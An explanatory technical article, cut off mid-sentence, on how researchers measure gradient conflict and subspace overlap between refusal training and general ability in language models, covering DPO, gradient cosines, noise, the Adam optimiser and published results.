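# Measuring gradient conflict and subspace overlap between safety and utility objectives in language models

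## What does it mean for safety and utility to conflict inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse requests for help with serious harm. All of this training changes the same network, and one kind can undo part of what another achieved. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or at following instructions, and later training on mathematics or code can make it more willing to answer a harmful request. "Utility" means general ability on tasks such as mathematics, coding, knowledge questions and instruction following. "Safety" in most of this research means refusing harmful requests, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning.

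One suspected cause of these losses is entanglement, which means that safety and utility depend on the same weights or internal representations, so changing one changes the other. Researchers try to measure entanglement by looking inside the network, and understanding their measurements requires some background on how training works.

### How training changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion. Most of them sit in large matrices, several to each layer of the network. A loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. When the examples are prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, the usual loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the desired answer. A probability of 0.5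 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each weight, and it points the way the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose two losses share the same weights, a safety loss with gradient $g_s$ and a utility loss with gradient $g_u$. A small step on the safety loss changes the utility loss by roughly $-\eta \langle g_s, g_u \rangle$, where $\langle g_s, g_u \rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the weight-by-weight products of the two gradients. The safety step therefore lowers the utility loss when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative. The literature calls the negative case gradient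 conflict.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_s = (2, -1)$ and $g_u = (1, 3)$. The gradients have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second, and their inner product is $2 - 3 = -1$. A safety step with $\eta = 0.01$ therefore raises the utility loss by about 0.01. This estimate holds only for small steps because of curvature, which is the change in the gradient as the weights move. The gradient cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, so it lies between -1 and 1.

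Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trained only an addition to it, the product $BA$ of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. The number of columns in $B$, called the rank, caps the number of independent directions in which the addition can act. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. If later measurements show that a LoRA update occupies few directions, this is partly because the method limits the rank.

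The simplest refusal training is supervised: collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and minimise the loss above. The main alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO needs two answers to each prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, the model answered each harmful prompt several times, and a prompt supplied a pair when the answers included both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion. The loss compares the model with a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before DPO. For any answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability above the copy's:

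$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model near the reference copy. A step on this loss makes the refusal more probable and the unsafe answer less probable, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Supervised training only does the raising. The two methods therefore give different safety gradients on the same prompts, and "the" safety gradient of a model does not exist until someone has chosen a loss and a dataset.

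### Two directions of damage

A model's alignment tax is the utility it loses through safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, on 10,000 safety examples. Supervised training raised its safety score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 56.6 to 97.3, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, from 67.3 to 57.1. DPO on its own produced almost the same safety score (97.7) but a much lower IFEval score (41.2).

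The damage varied by ability. After supervised training, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 71.1 to 70.0, and the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 1.7 points. So it matters a good deal which ability is used to measure utility.

Conversely, fine-tuning a model on a task can make it less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety, though less than harmful data does. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially complied with 1.5% of harmful requests. Twenty passes through a set of school mathematics problems raised that to 14.5%, and twenty passes through a set of database queries raised it to 45.0%. Training on a hundred openly harmful examples raised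 it to 100%. Twenty passes is heavy training, but five were enough to reach 7.6% with mathematics and 28.5% with database queries. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found substantial losses of safety after LoRA training on the same kind of mathematics, even though LoRA restricts updates to a few directions.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of damage in one experiment. The researchers followed a 32-billion-parameter model through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, and then through refusal training on 1,000 examples. They ran the refusal stage once with the DirectRefusal dataset, which contains short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and once with SafeChain, which contains long reasoning about each request.

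| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then refusal training on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or refusal training on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal training lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seems unavoidable when the stages follow one another. Later results make it hard to accept that the size of the loss is fixed. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the DirectRefusal training on a 7-billion-parameter relative of the same model, and average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model reword the training examples in its own style before learning from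 them, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, while the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result with DPO. Training on human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too often and forget earlier abilities, while training on refusals it had generated itself did not. The loss of utility can also be small. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five existing safety methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and average utility fell from 65.5 to between 60.0 and 63.5. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of the five caused no measurable loss. Much of the apparent conflict between safety and utility may come from a mismatch between the model and the particular examples used to train it.

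### Gradients, updates and activations

Scores before and after training show that something went wrong, but they don't locate it. For that, researchers compare one of three things.

A gradient shows the direction in which a given loss would move a model's weights from their current values. It depends on the model, the loss and the calibration set, which is the small sample of safety or utility data used to compute it.

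An update is the difference between the weights after and before a whole stage of training. It is the sum of every step, including those that later steps reversed, so it does not show the path that training took.

Activations are the numbers a network's layers compute as it processes a prompt. They show how the model represents the particular prompts chosen for it, and measuring them doesn't require training. Two models with very different weights can have similar activations, and a small change in weights can alter activations a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

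Gradients and updates for a single layer are matrices with millions of entries, so many comparisons keep only their main directions. The tool for finding these is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction, turns it into one output direction and stretches it by a factor called a singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A matrix with two rows and two columns has at most two pieces:

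$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, 3)$, which has the same direction and three times the length. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ leaves the vector unchanged. The singular values are 3 and 1. These two vectors keep their directions because the matrix is symmetric. In general, the output direction differs from the input direction. Squaring and adding the entries gives 10 for the whole matrix and 9 for the larger piece, so that piece alone retains 90% of the matrix by this measure.

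The directions of the pieces with the largest singular values span the principal subspace. In the example, keeping one piece gives the line through $(1, 1)$. Researchers might keep dozens of directions out of thousands in a real layer. Subspace overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two principal subspaces share directions.

### Conflict in behaviour, in gradients and in subspaces

"Conflict" can refer to three different findings, none of which implies another without further argument. Behavioural conflict means that training which improves measured safety lowers measured utility, or the reverse. Gradient conflict means that the safety and utility gradients have a negative inner product at particular weights. Subspace conflict, the loosest term, means that safety training and utility training work in overlapping principal subspaces, so each could overwrite the other's changes.

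People ultimately care about a model's behaviour, but behaviour is hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the model that judges the answers. So when a metric fails to predict a behavioural loss, the metric may be bad, or the measured loss may be partly noise.

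A gradient conflict may not affect a model's behaviour, because a loss is only a proxy for behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, found that DPO perfectly distinguished good refusals from harmful answers in its training pairs, but the model's freely written answers did not change and it kept complying with harmful requests. If a loss can improve that much without visibly changing behaviour, a slight rise in a utility loss after a safety step may also have no visible effect.

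A drop in a model's safety also does not prove that the gradients conflicted. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless fine-tuning can begin almost at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still drift into them, because curvature bends its path. Safety can also fall without any training, when there are no gradients to conflict. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be set to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) turned this setting on in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%.

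Subspace overlap does not measure whether two updates move in the same or opposite directions. Multiplying the small matrix above by -1 leaves its principal subspace unchanged, as the line through $(1, 1)$. An update therefore overlaps as completely with its exact reversal as with an identical update. This is consistent with the finding in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) that harmful and helpful fine-tuning share leading directions. The paper interprets these directions as a general learning subspace that many kinds of training use, not as a subspace specific to safety.

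Gradients can also conflict without any overlap between their leading directions. Suppose a layer's safety gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 0 and -1, and its utility gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 10 and 1. Their leading directions are orthogonal, so an overlap computed from those directions alone is zero. The inner product is still -1, and it comes entirely from the small third entries, which the overlap calculation excludes.

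A model can also stop acting on a distinction that is still present in its activations. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained three models on 300 harmful request-and-answer pairs, after which they complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of the models' later layers. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time.

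## How is the cosine between a safety gradient and a utility gradient computed?

The gradient cosine takes one model, two losses and a calibration set for each loss. A researcher runs the safety examples through the model, averages the safety loss over them, and uses backpropagation (the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network) to find the safety gradient. The utility examples give the utility gradient in the same way, at the same weights. The cosine of the angle between the two is

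$$\cos(g_s, g_u) = \frac{\langle g_s, g_u \rangle}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|}$$

where $\|g\|$ is the length of a gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### From an angle to a change in loss

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model on utility data and takes one step of size $h$, which moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - h g_u$. Over so short a distance the safety loss $L_s$ is nearly a straight slope. Its change is therefore close to the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's safety derivative times the distance that weight moved:

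$$L_s(\theta - h g_u) - L_s(\theta) \approx -h\,\langle g_s, g_u \rangle = -h\,\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|\cos(g_s, g_u)$$

If the safety gradient is $g_s = (3, 4)$ and the utility gradient is $g_u = (4, -4)$, their inner product is $12 - 16 = -4$. Their lengths are 5 and about 5.66, so the cosine is about -0.14. A gradient descent step on the utility loss with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by about 0.04. A step on the safety loss with the same learning rate would raise the utility loss by about the same amount, because the inner product doesn't depend on the order of the two gradients.

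The damage to safety depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. If the utility gradient were $(40, -40)$, the cosine would still be -0.14, but an update with the same step size would raise the safety loss by 0.4. A model with a cosine of -0.5 and short gradients can have a smaller increase in safety loss per step than a model with a cosine of -0.05 and long ones. Comparing the damage across models, layers or stages of training therefore requires both the cosines and the gradient lengths.

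The step in the first example lowers the utility loss by about $h\|g_u\|^2$, or 0.32, so the safety loss rises by 0.125 for each unit the utility loss falls. In general, this ratio is $-\cos(g_s, g_u) \times \|g_s\| / \|g_u\|$. It is close to zero at any angle when the safety gradient is very short, as it can be in a model that already refuses reliably.

Some evidence suggests that gradient length matters in practice. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the 3,000 examples with the longest individual gradients from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. The model then gave unsafe answers to 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples with mid-length gradients and 2.1% before any fine-tuning. However, gradient length may partly be a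 marker for something else, since the examples with the longest gradients had very short answers, about 11.5 tokens on average. In an experiment with four tasks in a row, capping the gradient's length lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while training on the mid-length examples lowered it to 10.2%.

### A criterion from multi-task learning

The convention of treating a negative cosine as a conflict comes from research on training one network for several tasks at once. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) defined two task gradients as conflicting when their cosine is below zero. Their examples were image recognition and simulated robot control, not language models. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient.

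They did not think that conflict was harmful on its own. In joint training the step follows the sum (or average) of the gradients, and that can lower both losses even when the gradients conflict. With the gradients above, the sum is $(7, 0)$, and a step of 0.01 against it lowers the safety loss by about 0.21 and the utility loss by about 0.28. With the longer utility gradient $(40, -40)$ the sum is $(43, -36)$, and the safety loss rises by about 0.15. Yu and colleagues expected trouble when three conditions coincide: a negative cosine, very unequal lengths and high curvature. Under high curvature a straight-line estimate exaggerates the gain on the dominant task and understates the loss on the other one. To track the second condition they defined a gradient magnitude similarity,

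$$\Phi(g_s, g_u) = \frac{2\,\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|}{\|g_s\|^2 + \|g_u\|^2}$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. It is 0.99 for the first pair of gradients and 0.18 for the second.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this criterion to the gradients of a customer's fine-tuning task and a safety loss. Because it trains on both together, Yu and colleagues' reasoning still applies. That reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning on utility data alone, where the update includes no safety gradient to offset a negative inner product. The safety loss then rises, to first order, even if the two gradients have equal length.

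### Choosing a safety loss

Every paper uses the same cosine formula, but papers differ in the loss they use to compute the safety gradient. The most direct choice is the supervised loss on refusal text. Yi and colleagues consider this too sparse a signal because it depends only on the tokens of the target refusal. They prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's whole next-token distribution and that of a frozen copy of the aligned model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two agree.

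That loss has an awkward property as a measuring instrument. At the start of fine-tuning the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss sits exactly at its minimum. Its gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. Near the minimum the loss is shaped like a bowl, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the distance moved and $F$ is a matrix that never gives a negative value in this expression. After one utility step, $\Delta = -h g_u$, and the inner product of the safety gradient with the same utility gradient is

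$$\langle F\Delta, g_u \rangle = -h\, g_u^\top F g_u \le 0$$

So if the utility gradient has barely changed direction since the first step, the cosine can't be positive. It will be negative whenever fine-tuning changes the model's answers to the safety prompts, even if the model is only rewording its refusals. An early negative cosine under this loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is at risk of losing its refusals.

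A third option is the contrastive safety loss, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* as the loss on safe answers minus the loss on harmful answers to the same requests. With the same weights and data, this loss can give a cosine of the opposite sign from the refusal-text loss. Suppose the refusal loss has gradient $(2, 1)$, the loss on harmful answers has gradient $(2, -1)$, and the utility gradient is $(1, -0.5)$. The refusal loss gives a cosine of 0.6, which suggests no conflict. The contrastive gradient is $(2, 1) - (2, -1) = (0, 2)$, and its cosine with the utility gradient is -0.45. Both cosines are correct, because a utility step makes the refusal more probable but makes the harmful answer more probable by a larger factor.

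Something like this may happen in real fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, the loss on harmful answers also fell. Part of any such fall may have little to do with harm, since training a model to answer instructions at length plausibly makes every kind of direct answer more likely.

DPO is the fourth common choice, and at the start of training it is nearly the same as the third. When the model still equals its reference copy, every pair of answers has the same weight, and the DPO gradient is

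$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \nabla\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

At the start of training, the DPO gradient is the contrastive gradient multiplied by a constant, provided that both losses sum log-probabilities over whole answers instead of averaging them per token. The constant cancels in the cosine, so the two losses give the same value. Their cosines diverge later, once DPO weights the pairs unequally.

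### Data, weights and averages

The cosine depends on the calibration sets as much as on the loss. With the same model and safety set, Yi and colleagues found that the cosine changed sign when the customer's data included harmful examples.

Utility also covers many abilities, and averaging their gradients can hide a conflict. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$, the mathematics gradient is $(-1, 1)$ and the instruction-following gradient is $(1, 1)$. The safety gradient has a cosine of -0.71 with mathematics, 0.71 with instruction following, and 0 with their average. Sun and colleagues kept separate gradients for helpfulness and truthfulness data when they steered safety training away from directions important to utility. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model then scored 63.4 on IFEval, against 61.0 with one averaged gradient. This gap is weak evidence that separate gradients help,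 because when they changed only the number of calibration examples per ability, from 50 to 200, the score moved between 61.2 and 64.3 with no steady trend.

The next choice is which weights to include. Researchers compute cosines over the whole model, over one layer, over one matrix within a layer, or over an attention head, which is one of the parallel units in a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. The whole-model value is a weighted sum of the values for the separate layers:

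$$\cos(g_s, g_u) = \sum_{l} \frac{\|g_s^{l}\|\,\|g_u^{l}\|}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_u\|}\,\cos(g_s^{l}, g_u^{l})$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1 only if the two gradients distribute their length across the layers in the same proportions. Otherwise they add up to less, and the whole-model cosine is closer to zero than the weighted average of the layer cosines. Suppose two layers each have a cosine of -0.5. The safety gradient has length 10 in the first layer and 1 in the second, while the utility gradient has length 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The whole-model cosine is then about -0.1. It can therefore be small even when the gradients substantially oppose each other in every layer. It is still the right value for predicting the effect of a step relative to the two gradients' total lengths.

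With LoRA, the cosine depends on the random seed, even for the same model and data. If a full weight matrix has gradient $G$, LoRA's tall matrix $B$ has gradient $GA^\top$ and its short matrix $A$ has gradient $B^\top G$, up to a constant. In the standard set-up, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random entries, so at first only $B$ has a nonzero gradient, and the cosine compares $G_s A^\top$ for safety with $G_u A^\top$ for utility. These products depend only on the part of each gradient that lies in the span of $A$'s random rows, which at rank 8 covers eight input directions out of thousands. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, whereas Wu and colleagues took gradients from all the parameters, so there is little reason to expect their values to match.

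The result also depends on the order of averaging. A researcher can average the gradients over many examples and compute one cosine, or compute a cosine for each example and average those. Suppose the utility gradient is $(1, 0)$ and three safety examples have gradients $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-9, 0)$. The average of the three cosines is 0.33, but the cosine of the average gradient is -1. The cosine of the average gradient predicts the change in the average safety loss, while the average cosine describes how a typical example behaves. The difference can be large with real data. In Bach and colleagues' audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, the average gradient length was 16.8 in the group with the longest gradients and 1.35 in the group with the shortest. An average gradient over such a set mostly reflects the examples with brief answers, because their gradients are the longest.

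The sign of the cosine also depends on the convention. Wu and colleagues compare the direction that lowers the utility loss with the direction that *raises* the safety loss, so a positive cosine means conflict. Their values above 0.3 correspond to values below -0.3 in the usual convention.

### How large a cosine can arise by chance?

Unrelated vectors with many entries are almost always close to perpendicular. We can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If the second vector has length 1 and a random direction, its cosine with the first is then its first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 0.032 for 1,000 weights, 0.00024 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and about 0.00001 for eight billion weights.

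By that standard almost any measured cosine in a large model would count as overwhelming evidence of a relationship. The standard is too lenient, because gradients do not point in all directions with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues found that the safety gradient concentrates in a few dominant directions. If gradients vary with variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the typical chance cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

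$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose a gradient has a million entries, but 100 directions account for half of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. The effective dimension is then about 400, and the typical chance cosine is 0.05 instead of 0.001.

The average cosine expected by chance is not necessarily zero either, because two gradients from the same model may share a component unrelated to safety or the task, such as a push towards shorter answers or a particular format. To estimate a chance baseline, a researcher could replace the refusals with equally short, fixed replies to harmless requests, recompute the cosine with the same utility gradient many times, and see where the real value falls among the results. Cosines between pairs of unrelated utility tasks are also a useful comparison. If mathematics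 and translation regularly produce a cosine of -0.05, the same value between safety and utility is little evidence of a conflict specific to safety.

### Noise pulls the cosine towards zero

A gradient from a small calibration set is an estimate of the gradient over all the relevant data. The safety and utility estimates are $g_s + e_s$ and $g_u + e_u$, where $g_s$ and $g_u$ are the full-data gradients and the errors $e_s$ and $e_u$ have mean zero and are independent of each other. The errors leave the expected inner product unchanged but increase the expected squared lengths. For the safety estimate, the expected squared length is $\|g_s\|^2 + \sigma_s^2$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the expected squared length of $e_s$. The cosine's denominator is therefore too large on average, while its numerator is correct on average.

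Two independent batches of safety examples reveal how much too big. Their gradients share $g_s$ but not their errors, so the expected cosine between them is roughly

$$R_s = \frac{\|g_s\|^2}{\|g_s\|^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

and the same holds for utility. Substituting these into the cosine gives

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{R_s R_u}$$

If the true cosine is -0.4 and both values of $R$ are 0.25, the observed cosine is about -0.1. Psychologists use the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests.

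$\sigma_s^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the batch, so larger batches distort the cosine less. Suppose batches of 8 examples give $R = 0.25$ for both objectives. Batches of 72 would give $R = 0.75$, and the observed cosine would go from -0.1 to -0.3. A reader might conclude that the conflict had tripled, even though the model is the same. Differences between papers, or between a noisy layer and a quiet one, can arise in the same way.

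Dividing by $\sqrt{R_s R_u}$ corrects the shrinkage on average, but it also magnifies the random scatter and is useless when either $R$ is close to zero. The correction also assumes independent errors. If the safety and utility sets share prompts, their errors may be correlated, which can make the cosine too high or too low.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single example is enough to locate the safety gradient. Their evidence is the overlap between the leading subspaces of the single-example gradient and the batch gradient. This overlap cannot replace $R_s$ because it has no sign and omits everything beyond the leading directions, so it can be high when the ordinary cosine between the two gradients is low.

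### The TopK-Cosine proposal

Bach and colleagues ran into near-zero cosines and proposed a way round them. They wanted to know whether harmless examples with long gradients pull a model back towards its state before alignment. They computed a gradient for each of 500 Dolly examples and compared it with the "reversion direction", $r = \theta_{\text{pretrain}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}$, which is the weights of the original pretrained model minus those of the aligned one. Over all parameters the cosines were about 0.006. They blamed the number of dimensions, and introduced TopK-Cosine, which keeps only the $k$ weights with the largest entries in $r$, within a chosen part of the model:

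$$\text{TopK-Cos}(g, r) = \frac{\langle g_{I_k}, r_{I_k} \rangle}{\|g_{I_k}\|\,\|r_{I_k}\|}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of retained weights, and they used $k = 1000$. They tested the metric on one matrix in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value projection, which computes the information that attention passes between tokens. For the fifth of examples with the longest gradients, the average was 0.119 with TopK-Cosine and 0.029 with the ordinary cosine over the same matrix. (The paper's main text gives the 0.119 under the name of the 7-billion-parameter model, and its appendix gives it under the smaller one.)

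It is doubtful that high dimension explains the small cosines. It shrinks the cosines of *unrelated* vectors, but two vectors with a true cosine of 0.4 still have a cosine of 0.4 in a billion dimensions. One obvious explanation is that single-example gradients are very noisy, which strongly shrinks the measured cosine, as calculated in the previous section. The other is that the gradients are only weakly related.

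The value projection in this model has about 393,000 weights, so random directions would give cosines of around 0.0016, and the measured 0.029 is about 18 times that. With only the 1,000 selected weights, the chance level rises to 0.032, and the measured 0.119 is less than four times that. By this simple baseline, the larger cosine is not stronger evidence, because selecting weights raised the chance level by more than it raised the measured cosine. Real gradients need an empirical baseline in both cases.

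Bach and colleagues also report the correlation between the length of an example's gradient and its cosine with $r$. It is 0.41 for TopK-Cosine and 0.50 for the ordinary cosine, so the ordinary cosine did slightly better on this test. Neither cosine was correlated with a safety loss or with unsafe behaviour here, so these results do not show that either one predicts damage.

The reversion direction contains everything that changed between the pretrained and the aligned model, including the ability to follow instructions, so it is not a safety gradient. This limits the metric's use for measuring gradient conflict. The sign of the cosine is also easy to misread. Training subtracts the gradient, so with the definition as written, a positive cosine means that a step moves the weights away from the pretrained model. It would indicate reversion only if the code used the negative gradient. Bach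 and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and their method for selecting examples uses only gradient length.

### The optimiser changes the direction of the step

So far each step has followed the gradient exactly. Most fine-tuning of language models uses an optimiser called Adam, or its variant AdamW, and their steps point somewhere else. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, weight by weight, and takes the step

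$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, explain how both averages can turn a harmless gradient into a harmful step.

The first is momentum. With the usual settings, $m$ is 90% its previous value and 10% the current gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 1)$, the current utility gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the previous value of $m$ is $(0.5, -1)$. The new $m$ is $(0.55, -0.9)$. Its inner product with the safety gradient is -0.35, so the step raises the safety loss even though the two current gradients have a positive inner product.

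The optimiser also scales each weight's entry separately, which can change the sign of the inner product. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) gives an example that applies here. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the proposed direction is $(1, -0.5)$, so their inner product is 0.5. If the optimiser multiplies the direction's first entry by 0.1 and its second by 10, the direction becomes $(0.1, -5)$ and the inner product becomes -4.9. Adam rescales entries unevenly like this whenever one weight has had much larger gradients than another, because it divides each entry by that weight's typical gradient size.

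Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, worked out how uneven the scales must be to reverse the sign. For a positive cosine $c$, the largest scale must be at least

$$\frac{1 + c}{1 - c}$$

times the smallest. For a cosine of 0.5 the ratio is 3, for 0.1 it is 1.22, and for 0.02 it is only 1.04. According to Liu and colleagues, Adam's scales routinely differ by several orders of magnitude in trained networks. The condition makes a reversal possible, not certain, since the large and small scales also have to fall on the right weights. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so a slightly negative cosine can go with a harmless step. When a raw cosine is close to zero, its sign is a poor guide to what Adam will do.

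Measurements of how often this happens come from small networks that solve physics equations, not from language models. In the experiments in *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, every step began with a direction that conflicted with none of the training losses. The paper reports how often the optimiser's output then conflicted with at least one of them, for three equations:

| Optimiser | Momentum | Separate scale for each weight | Steps with a conflict (%) |
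|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | No | No | 0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Yes | No | 51.3–86.3 |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 0–24.7 |
| Adam | Yes | Yes | 12.8–64.6 |

Momentum seems to have been the greater problem in these networks. The rates may be quite different in language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of network.

To predict the effect of Adam, a researcher can replace the gradient in the first-order formula with Adam's actual step, $\Delta\theta$. The change in the safety loss is then about $\langle g_s, \Delta\theta \rangle$. Computing the step requires the optimiser's running averages from the fine-tuning run, which published models rarely include. With AdamW, the step should also include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero regardless of the current gradients.

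With Adam, the length of the utility gradient also has little effect on the damage to safety. Multiplying the utility loss by ten multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by ten once the moving averages have adjusted, so the step hardly changes. The length of the safety gradient still matters as much as before.

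## What values of the gradient cosine have been measured?

Researchers have published only a few cosines between safety and utility gradients, and most are small. In all the values reported here, including those from Wu and colleagues, a negative cosine means conflict. The researchers agree that harmful fine-tuning data conflicts with safety. For harmless data, one group found no conflict, two found conflict on some training steps, and one found a clear conflict in many layers.

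### Harmful data

Yi and colleagues mixed harmful requests and answers into a customer's fine-tuning data in different proportions. They then measured the cosine between the gradient of that data and the safety gradient:

| Share of harmful examples (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | -0.05 | -0.09 | -0.13 | -0.16 |

They don't specify the model, the weights or the training step behind these values. By default, they fine-tune Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, using rank-8 LoRA and batches of 10 examples. The harmless data in that set-up is SST2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative.

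A cosine of -0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 99 degrees, so the gradients are close to perpendicular even when all of the customer's data is harmful. This is surprisingly little opposition, because Yi and colleagues took the harmful and safety examples from the same source, so one set trains the model to answer the kind of request that the other trains it to refuse. If direct opposition produces only -0.16 in this set-up, a value of -0.05 on harmless data would not be negligible.

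The steady fall from 0.02 to -0.16 is roughly what mixing two datasets would produce anyway. The gradient of the mixture is a weighted average of a harmless gradient and a harmful one. Suppose these two have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. If the harmful share is $h$, the cosine of the mixture with the safety gradient is

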